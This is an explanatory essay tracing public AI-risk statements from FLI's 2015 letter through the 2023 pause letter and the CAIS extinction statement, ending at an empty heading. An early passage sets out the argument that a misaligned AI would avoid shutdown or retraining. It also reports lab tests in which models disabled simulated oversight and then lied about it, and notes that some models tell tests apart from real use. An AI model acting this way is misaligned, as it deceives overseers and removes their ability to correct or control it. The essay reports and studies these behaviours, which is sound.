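# How public demands on AI risk moved from mitigation to prohibition, 2023 to 2025

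## What a public statement on AI risk can ask for

A public statement on AI risk is a short text that an organisation drafts and asks researchers, executives and other public figures to sign. Some statements ask for research or caution, and others ask for an activity to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking AI laboratories to halt their largest training runs for six months. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no end date. Many people signed both. How much the two requests differ depends on what their terms mean and what the signatories feared.

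### The technology and the fear

Only a few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few companies can afford to compete, since building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed. Engineers set up a network of adjustable numbers, feed it an immense quantity of text and images, and let an algorithm change the numbers whenever the output is wrong. They do not write the model's behaviour by hand. The first stage, pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and is what people usually mean by a large training run. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalising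 others.

Large training runs are an attractive target for restrictions on AI because they are expensive, hard to hide and rare. But restricting them would limit less of AI progress than it once would have. According to the same report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing time when a model works on a problem, and less from size.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary a good deal. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divided that into ten abilities such as reasoning and memory, and scored GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, at 57%. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a rather different test, $100 billion in profit. (Dan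 Hendrycks, the first author, directs the Center for AI Safety, or CAIS, a San Francisco nonprofit whose home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, lists safety research, the training of researchers and advocacy for safety standards as its work.)

The October 2025 statement used "superintelligence" for a higher level of capability, AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. AI well below that level can be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI that could engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid might arrive before AGI, and a ban on superintelligence alone would not cover either kind.

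The route to superintelligence that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Each generation would be better at building the next, and human researchers would no longer set the pace of progress. By September 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were describing the training of new models as increasingly automated, although people at OpenAI still directed the experiments that the AI systems ran (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*). That same month, some of the field's pioneers warned that the "window for action may close" once AI begins improving itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

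The usual argument that AI could threaten human survival starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. During training, the goals "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

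Suppose developers build a system far more capable than any person, and its goal differs from the one they meant to give it. Switching it off or retraining it would keep it from reaching its goal, so plans that succeed will tend to include a way to avoid both. If the system is capable enough, people may be unable to block those plans. People also depend on land, energy and materials that have other uses. If the system's goal gives human survival no weight, its plans need not keep people alive, even if it bears them no malice.

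Experts dispute each step. The report lists three conditions that would have to coincide before people lost control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem longer than most, hold one of the bleakest views. In *The Problem* (2024), they expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

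In laboratory tests, models instructed to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. These tests show that the behaviour can occur, but they are weak evidence about how often it would occur without pressure from the experimenters. The report, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, and that the relevant capabilities were improving.

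### Seven questions for any demand

Two people can share this fear and still want very different things done about it. Seven questions bring the differences out.

1. *Whom do the signatories address?* Companies, governments and fellow researchers can do different things, and a text that addresses everyone may oblige no one.
2. *What is to stop?* It might be training, release to the public, one particular use, or nothing at all.
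3. *At what threshold?* Hardly anyone wants to stop all AI, so there has to be a line.
4. *For how long?*
5. *Who must prove what?* Either the critics have to show that the activity is dangerous, or the developers have to show that it is safe.
6. *What would lift the restriction?* A date, a finished piece of work, a finding, a vote.
7. *Who enforces it?* Without an answer, the demand rests on goodwill.

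A threshold for restricting AI is hard to set, whether it refers to computing power or to abilities. Developers know before a training run begins whether it will cross a computing threshold, and inspectors can count chips. But computing power is only a proxy for dangerous abilities, and it is a less accurate one than in 2023 because gains now come from post-training. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the proxy less accurate still, because it can spread abilities to models that no large run produced. It cannot advance the frontier, however, since the stronger model must already exist. A threshold based on abilities addresses the danger directly, but developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Test results are also an unreliable guide to performance in real use, and some models now distinguish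 tests from real use. A ban on AI above a certain level of ability therefore has to rely on forecasts or allow the training to happen first.

Who carries the burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Assigning the burden of proof is a way of deciding who bears the consequences of this uncertainty. Development continues while critics look for evidence if the burden is on them, but if it is on developers, development waits and people go without any benefits it would have brought in the meantime.

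Mitigation is the mildest demand. It means reducing a risk while the activity that causes it continues, as seat belts do for driving. An example in AI is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but most such commitments remain voluntary.

A pause stops the activity for a stated time or until a stated piece of work is finished. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until the hazards were better understood. Their colleagues complied, and the work resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

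The word "moratorium" is more useful if kept for a pause that a public authority imposes, though people often apply it to that episode too. The answer to the seventh question is quite different for such a pause. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered a three-month shutdown of the country's seven oldest nuclear reactors. None of them returned to service. Opponents of a temporary stop sometimes suspect that it will become permanent, and the German case gives them some reason to.

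A red line forbids one specific use or behaviour and leaves related ones alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans chlorine as a weapon but lets waterworks disinfect with it. Red lines work well when people can tell what is forbidden from what is allowed. They suit AI less well where the same ability serves both, since a system that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them.

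A conditional prohibition has no end date and is lifted only when stated conditions are met. A close precedent is the legally enforceable ban on human reproductive cloning that a panel of the US National Academies recommended in 2002. The panel said the ban should be reconsidered only if a new scientific review found the procedures likely to be safe and effective, and if a broad national dialogue also favoured reopening the matter. FLI's conditions of October 2025, scientific consensus on safety and public support, are very similar.

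A pause "until the work is done" ends when the safety researchers finish, whatever they find, unless someone decides to extend it. A conditional prohibition can sound similar, but it stays in place if the results are discouraging or if there are none. Someone who doubts that the safety problem can be solved might reasonably see the pause as a delay and the prohibition as close to a permanent ban.

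### What organisers asked for before 2023

FLI's earlier statements are among the mildest, which is partly why almost everyone in the field could sign them. The institute circulated an open letter at its conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and made it public about a week later. By then, more than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it, including all three co-founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The letter has since gained more than 11,000 signatures in total.

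The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for more research. The signatories wanted AI to be robust and beneficial, which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They wrote hopefully about ending disease and poverty, and more briefly about avoiding "potential pitfalls". Only the first of the seven questions has a real answer, AI researchers and whoever funds them, and even that is loose. The signatories did not ask for anything to stop, so there was no threshold to set and nothing to enforce. Such a request is also easy to satisfy. On 15 January Elon Musk, who had signed, announced $10 million for research grants, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported at the time.

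The signatories included the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; Demis Hassabis, who runs what is now Google DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, soon to be a co-founder of OpenAI; and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, also signed, as did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought one-sided coverage of the dangers was damaging the field's reputation. Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people like them and those who feared extinction, so a signature is poor evidence of how dangerous the signer thought AI was.

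However, the twelve-page paper attached to the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), closes with the concern that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" through the rise of superintelligences that do not act as people wish. It proposes more research on control. The later demands for a prohibition therefore cannot be explained simply by the discovery of a new danger, since some of the same people had already considered that danger in 2015.

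Two years later FLI gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. A pause was already in force when the biologists met there, but the AI researchers had no pause and did not ask for one. They produced a list of principles instead. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure, which favoured wording that few could object to. Staff condensed existing proposals into a draft and revised it after surveying the participants. Small groups then reworked the draft at the conference, and a final survey measured support for each version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of those present.

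Even so, some people signed with reservations. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against assuming any upper limit on future AI, but disliked that it seemed to suggest superhuman AI was near. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI.

Three of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern issues that later statements took up. Principle 21 calls for "planning and mitigation efforts" in proportion to the expected impact of catastrophic risks. Principle 22 comes nearest to a restriction, requiring "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It identifies the systems it covers and gives a rough threshold, but doesn't specify which measures would count as strict, who would judge them,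 or what would happen to a developer who ignored them. Principle 23 permits the development of superintelligence only if the aim is to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit everyone, not a single state or organisation. Because this condition concerns only the developer's aims, a developer with good intentions but no means of controlling the system would meet it.

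## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

Six years after Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its central request was that "all AI labs" immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, and competitors were rushing out their own products. The letter was dated 22 March and reached the newspapers a week later.

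### What FLI asked for

The request to "all AI labs" applied in practice to only a handful of companies, because no others could have trained such a system in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, refers to "a very small pool of actors". It says the letter did not call for a "pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". Companies could keep selling their existing models, and FLI hoped they would use the time to make those models more accurate, transparent and trustworthy.

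The letter justified the pause with four questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and jobs were already topical in early 2023, but the last two questions were about systems that did not yet exist. FLI wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. FLI quoted that statement in the letter and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

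The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". A lab that paused alone would fall behind the others and make no one much safer, so each lab would have needed a way to check on the rest. FLI did not explain how they would do this, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the day the news broke. If the labs could not agree quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter included no other means of enforcement, and FLI did not say which governments it meant or what law they would use.

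The letter puts the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks are manageable. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors were to check compliance. Any system that followed the protocols was to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the phrase criminal courts use for their highest standard of proof. In a footnote, FLI claimed ample legal precedent for this standard, but its example, the OECD's AI principles, requires only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". An ordinary car meets that weaker test, though hardly anyone would call a car safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

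When the pause would end is less clear than the headline suggests. Six months was a minimum, and the letter contains no rule for what happens if the protocols are unfinished by then. Three weeks later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the organisers described their request as a pause "until they have protocols in place" that ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. On that reading it was already close to a conditional prohibition, at least for models above GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised on the text, told a press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere", and that "more ambitious" proposals would have to follow, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*. (Mila is the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.)

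FLI's precedents also include both temporary and longer-lasting restrictions. In its FAQ, FLI cited the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s, which was temporary. The letter cites human cloning, changes to the human germline, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. None of these is an example of a six-month pause, and many countries still ban human cloning.

### Computing power as a stand-in for capability

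An inspector cannot measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI proposed using training compute instead, meaning the total amount of computation used in a training run. It said most researchers considered this "a good proxy" for how powerful the resulting system is. A pause could then apply to every run above some threshold.

*Policymaking in the Pause* contains the fuller argument. Compute largely tracked a general-purpose model's capabilities and the size of its risks, and it was easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms because few companies made the necessary chips or the machinery to produce them. Governments could therefore make access to large amounts of compute depend on a risk assessment. They would monitor data centres, require chip makers and cloud providers to identify their customers, and require chips to have internal software that alerted regulators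 to an unauthorised run. The cloud rule was meant to close a gap, since companies under US chip export controls had been renting computing power abroad.

FLI never put a number on the threshold, and it would have struggled to because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4. The policy paper relies on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 used roughly eight times as much compute as the next-largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A rival lab planning a training run of about GPT-4's size could not have known whether it would exceed the threshold. A regulator could have picked a round number, as lawmakers later did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked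 the order. The European Union provided for a threshold in its AI Act of 2024, and California's governor vetoed a bill that contained another.

The recommendation on compute was one of seven in the paper. FLI also wanted mandatory third-party audits, national AI agencies, strict liability for harm, measures against model leaks, more money for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. Governments could have adopted all of these without a pause, and FLI offered them "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". Most of the paper is a programme of mitigation, and the pause was meant to allow time for it. FLI conceded that six months might not be long enough to carry it all out, but argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while lawmakers worked.

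### Who signed, and why

More than 1,100 people had signed when Kahn reported the letter on 29 March. The number passed 20,000 by mid-April and 30,000 by September. FLI's page showed 31,810 in August 2026, so few people have signed since the first six months. The best-known signatories were Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, also signed. FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

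Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. FLI later tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum in *FLI open letter*, and readers argued about whether it was too early. Some feared it would look like a false alarm. Chris Leong thought the letter was opening the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme. Greg Colbourn, who had stayed up late drafting a case for a global moratorium, was glad to see it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in TIME that he did not sign because he thought FLI was "asking for too little".

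In *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), tried to find out what the early signatories had been thinking. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories, while others filled in a form.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect" one. A large majority also did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. Of two computer scientists who signed, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

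They signed to say publicly that they thought AI development was going too fast. Some also hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, while others wanted to prompt regulators to act or make the public pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. None thought the free market could handle AI alone, but they disagreed about how strict regulation should be. Perilli did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, while James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try.

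This was a course paper with no peer review, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was tiny and self-selected. About three quarters of their emails produced no contribution, and people who were uneasy about having signed may have been keener to explain themselves, so the proportions mean little. Their figure of over 50,000 signatures within two months also doesn't match FLI's own count, which was still below 32,000 three years later. But the interviews do show that some well-informed people signed a demand they neither expected nor entirely wanted companies to meet, which makes counting signatures a poor way to measure support for a pause.

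### Objections and replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT on 13 April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier draft had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman said it was not and would not be for some time, and that in this sense the letter was "sort of silly", according to Gizmodo. He also complained that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised "all sorts of safety issues" which FLI had left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). He probably meant plug-ins, which let the model search the web and run code.

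FLI had already partly answered the first complaint by proposing compute as the measure, but it gave no number. It had no good answer to the second. A limit on training would not have covered connecting an existing model to new tools, because that takes no larger training run. *Policymaking in the Pause* mentions plug-ins only when discussing who should pay for damage.

Altman's remarks also make it doubtful that the pause would have affected OpenAI much. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months. If so, OpenAI could have met FLI's main request without changing its schedule, and the pause would mainly have constrained competitors such as Google, which was developing Gemini. However, analysts at Morgan Stanley had concluded from chip sales in February that GPT-5 was already in training. By July 2026 Altman was himself discussing a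 "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, doubted that "asking one particular group to pause" would solve anything. He said he didn't "really understand who they're saying could stop", or whether every country would agree to stop (Pringle, 2023, *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*). He preferred to identify and work on the "tricky areas". Microsoft had invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI that January, but that doesn't affect whether his objection is sound.

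FLI replied that the pause concerned only the largest developers, and that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". It added that nobody wins by being first to build a system that nobody can control. The argument about catching up is a decent one, but only for a short pause. Anyone who wants a stop lasting years has to explain how to get other countries to join it. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind these models, also objected to the fallback of government intervention. He called the moratorium "a terrible idea", said that only governments could enforce it, and thought that governments halting technologies they don't understand would set a terrible precedent. FLI more or less agreed with him about enforcement, which is why it had asked governments to step in.

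The angriest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is to a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a co-author. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also criticised the letter's priorities: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Gebru and Bender criticised the letter on Twitter, where Bender wrote that the dangers were about the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and to nature, and had never been about "too powerful" AI. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work FLI also cited, told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to worsen risks like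 nuclear war and climate change. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen".

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and FLI president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing someone for one sentence did not imply that they endorsed the letter. The FAQ lists discrimination, misinformation and labour-market damage among harms that FLI was already working on, and two of the letter's four questions are about such harms. All of this is true, but it doesn't fully answer Mitchell's point about priorities. FLI wanted to stop only the training of bigger models, and it expressly left alone the systems already on the market, which were doing the harm she was talking about.

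Fortune (2023) reported that Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, called the six-month pause "foolish" and "anti-humanist" at a London festival and argued that governments should speed AI up to help solve social problems. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he accused the letter's writers of "virtue signaling", as if they alone cared about humanity, and said this damaged their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that rushing into fundamental disruption was not necessarily a race worth winning and that the public did not want runaway technologies.

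Struckman and Kupiec's interviews partly support Hoffman's charge, since many signatories signed mainly to send a signal. But they meant it for regulators and the public at least as much as for developers, and a signal can be sincere. Others suspected Musk of trying to hold back a competitor. His foundation was a major donor to FLI, and he had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, according to a news report that a reader quoted under Stein-Perlman's post. Tegmark found the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had played no part in the drafting, which is better evidence about FLI's motives than about Musk's.

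### After the six months

The six months ended on 22 September 2023. The Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between the companies had, if anything, intensified. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. He blamed a "race to the bottom", in which executives could not stop work while their competitors continued.

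Aguirre had by then put his hopes in the AI safety summit that the British government was planning for November. He called it the best bet for "slowing down" development, and Axios noticed the change of wording from a pause to a slowdown. He considered the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from companies "not nearly up to the task". He hoped for US legislation in 2024, but Congress passed no law of the kind he wanted. He also took some encouragement from China, where companies needed official approval before releasing a chatbot to the public. To Aguirre this proved that governments can slow AI down when they want to. It partly answers Gates, although approving products is not the same as limiting training.

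In *The Pause Letter*, FLI's assessment on the first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the companies had admitted the dangers but had not paused. "If anything they have sped up", he wrote, with vast investments in infrastructure to train still larger models. He was happier with governments, since Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. But he noted that the most powerful systems remained "largely ungoverned".

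It is hard to tell how much of that activity FLI can take credit for. Axios thought the letter had helped to make deep fears about AI respectable, which seems right. But the European Union was already working on the AI Act before the letter appeared, as FLI's own policy paper shows, and ChatGPT would have worried legislators even without the letter.

In 2023 FLI had appealed to the labs first, and to governments only if the labs failed to act. In his anniversary article, Aguirre addressed lawmakers instead. He wrote that developers had shown beyond all doubt that their main commitment was to speed, so safety "will have to be imposed from the outside". He also made a new argument, that there was "no reason to believe" vastly more powerful and uncontrollable systems were necessary for better healthcare or scientific discovery, and he wanted investment to go to controllable systems that solve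 specific problems. The original letter had left room for training to resume once it was safe, but there is much less reason to resume it quickly if the benefits don't depend on larger models.

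## The May 2023 sentence on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a 22-word statement that the heads of the leading AI labs were willing to sign. The signatories agreed that the world should make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside its work on other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

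### What the signatories agreed to

None of the seven questions has a real answer in this sentence. A "global priority" applies to everyone, so the signatories addressed nobody in particular. As in FLI's 2015 letter, they did not ask for anything to stop, so they gave no measure, threshold or date. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) listed more gaps on the day of publication, including which risks the signatories meant, how severe they thought those risks were, and who should deal with them.

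Anyone who is sure that AI cannot kill everybody could not honestly sign the sentence, but a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and a person who puts it at 90% both could. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war concerns how much effort the risk deserves, not how large it is. The Center for AI Safety itself blurred this distinction in the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the signatories had not made. The comparison also isn't very demanding. One sympathetic reader remarked that governments handle pandemics and nuclear weapons badly, so equal attention to AI would be little comfort.

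In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, came closest to naming a measure. He called for "guardrails" and new institutions, and said that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI. Such cooperation could range from a hotline between capitals to a treaty banning whole classes of AI system.

A supporter of a complete ban could sign the statement too, because a ban would also reduce the risk. One signatory, Yoshua Bengio, already favoured a partial ban. Shortly before the launch, CAIS had summarised his recent writing, in which he recommended more safety research and, for the time being, forbidding AI systems to pursue goals in the real world. Other signatories ran companies that were "furiously racing" to build the technology ahead of their competitors, as Roose (2023) wrote in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry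 Leaders Warn*. They evidently took "mitigating" in its usual sense of reducing a risk while the activity continues.

### Why one sentence, and who signed it

In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that a short text would make it easier. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the worry. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher may keep quiet about a fear because she expects her colleagues to think she is a crank, while they keep quiet for the same reason. A public list of names can help them speak up by showing that others share their fear.

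Hendrycks similarly told Roose that even people in the field believed there were only "a handful of doomers", although many expressed concern in private, and that for some industry leaders the statement was a "coming-out". He had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message. Fewer people would also have signed, since every added proposal gives somebody a reason to refuse. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, suggested using a single sentence because he thought it would draw a broader consensus than a letter.

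CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about AI's dangers. It then reached the labs, where some employees signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, because FLI had learned in March that such checks were needed. More than 350 people had signed by the launch.

Few people at the leading labs had signed FLI's letter. Three of the labs' chief executives signed the CAIS statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Bill Gates also signed, although he had dismissed the pause as no solution. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Emad Mostaque signed both texts. Several signatories, including Angela Kane,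 a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, had worked on pandemics or nuclear war, the two risks the statement compared with AI. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, which mattered because a standard objection to the pause had been that China would not join.

Hendrycks credited the breadth of this list to brevity, which was probably only part of the reason. A short text can still make a major demand, such as "stop training now". The executives could sign because CAIS didn't ask them to do anything. Altman had objected to FLI's letter in April, and he could sign the new sentence without changing his mind about that. The signatures are good evidence that lab leaders took the danger seriously, or at least were willing to say so in public, but they are almost no evidence of support for any restriction.

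The most conspicuous person not to sign was Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. CAIS said in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed. LeCun had signed FLI's mild letter of 2015, but signing this sentence would have meant endorsing extinction as a risk worth the world's attention. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter, had also not signed at the launch. Supporters guessed that CAIS had not asked him, or had thought him too controversial.

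### Marketing, capture and vagueness

The statement drew suspicion within hours. In the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had once asked for regulation too, which gave them a say when legislators wrote the rules. Economists call the result regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding.

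Altman's conduct that month made it reasonable to suspect that he wanted regulation to keep start-ups out. He favoured government licences for makers of the most advanced models, which a rich company can afford more easily than a newcomer. He had also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because he thought the European Union's planned AI law went too far, and then partly retracted the threat. But he could consistently want strict rules for the most powerful systems and dislike the broader European ones. He and two colleagues had also just proposed an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, which would have been a strange proposal if his only aim was to keep start-ups out.

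The capture theory fits the sentence badly, because the sentence proposes no rule that could favour anyone. It also doesn't explain why most of the signatories, who were academics, signed. An essay in Undark argued that academics have a motive too, because if AI could end human existence, the people who study it are doing important work. "Doomsaying is great marketing", it concluded. Academics do gain from attention to their subject, but the same reasoning would dismiss a virologist who warns about pandemics, and a motive for giving a warning doesn't determine whether the warning is true.

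The marketing charge is simpler when aimed at the companies. Brian Merchant, a Los Angeles Times columnist, had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power served Altman's marketing strategy. The reasoning is that a product that might destroy the world must be powerful. But few industries advertise this way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said that, if anything, executives toned it down for the press. He is one witness, and he was attacking both companies at the time, but his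 account matches what Hendrycks had said about private fears three years earlier. Executives can also be sincerely afraid while recognizing that the fear helps their business.

A better criticism is that the sentence let companies appear responsible without giving anything up. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas, who pointed out that a pause would "risk freezing OpenAI's lead", while a request for mitigation left the company free to carry on. CAIS had no real answer to this. It wanted the executives to sign, and they would sign only a text that did not bind them.

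Critics also complained that nobody could tell what the signatories wanted or feared. Undark asked what "mitigating" extinction would even look like, and predicted vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* argued that without a specific pathway to extinction, people are left with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it. CAIS had published accounts of how things might go wrong. It divided AI's risks into eight categories, and its summary of Bengio's views described four ways in which an AI system might come to pursue goals that clash with human interests:

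- A malicious person gives the system a harmful goal.
- Its developers specify a goal badly.
- The system adopts a harmful intermediate goal on the way to a harmless one.
- Competition among AI systems favours the selfish ones, as evolution does among animals.

So the explanations existed, but signing the sentence did not commit anyone to them.

Others thought the comparison itself was wrong. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were the real, existing risks. Many researchers who study present harms objected on similar grounds, as they had in March, pointing to bias and misinformation. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and he listed systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones. Societies generally can, but a government's attention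 is limited, and he was asking for some of it.

### What governments did with it

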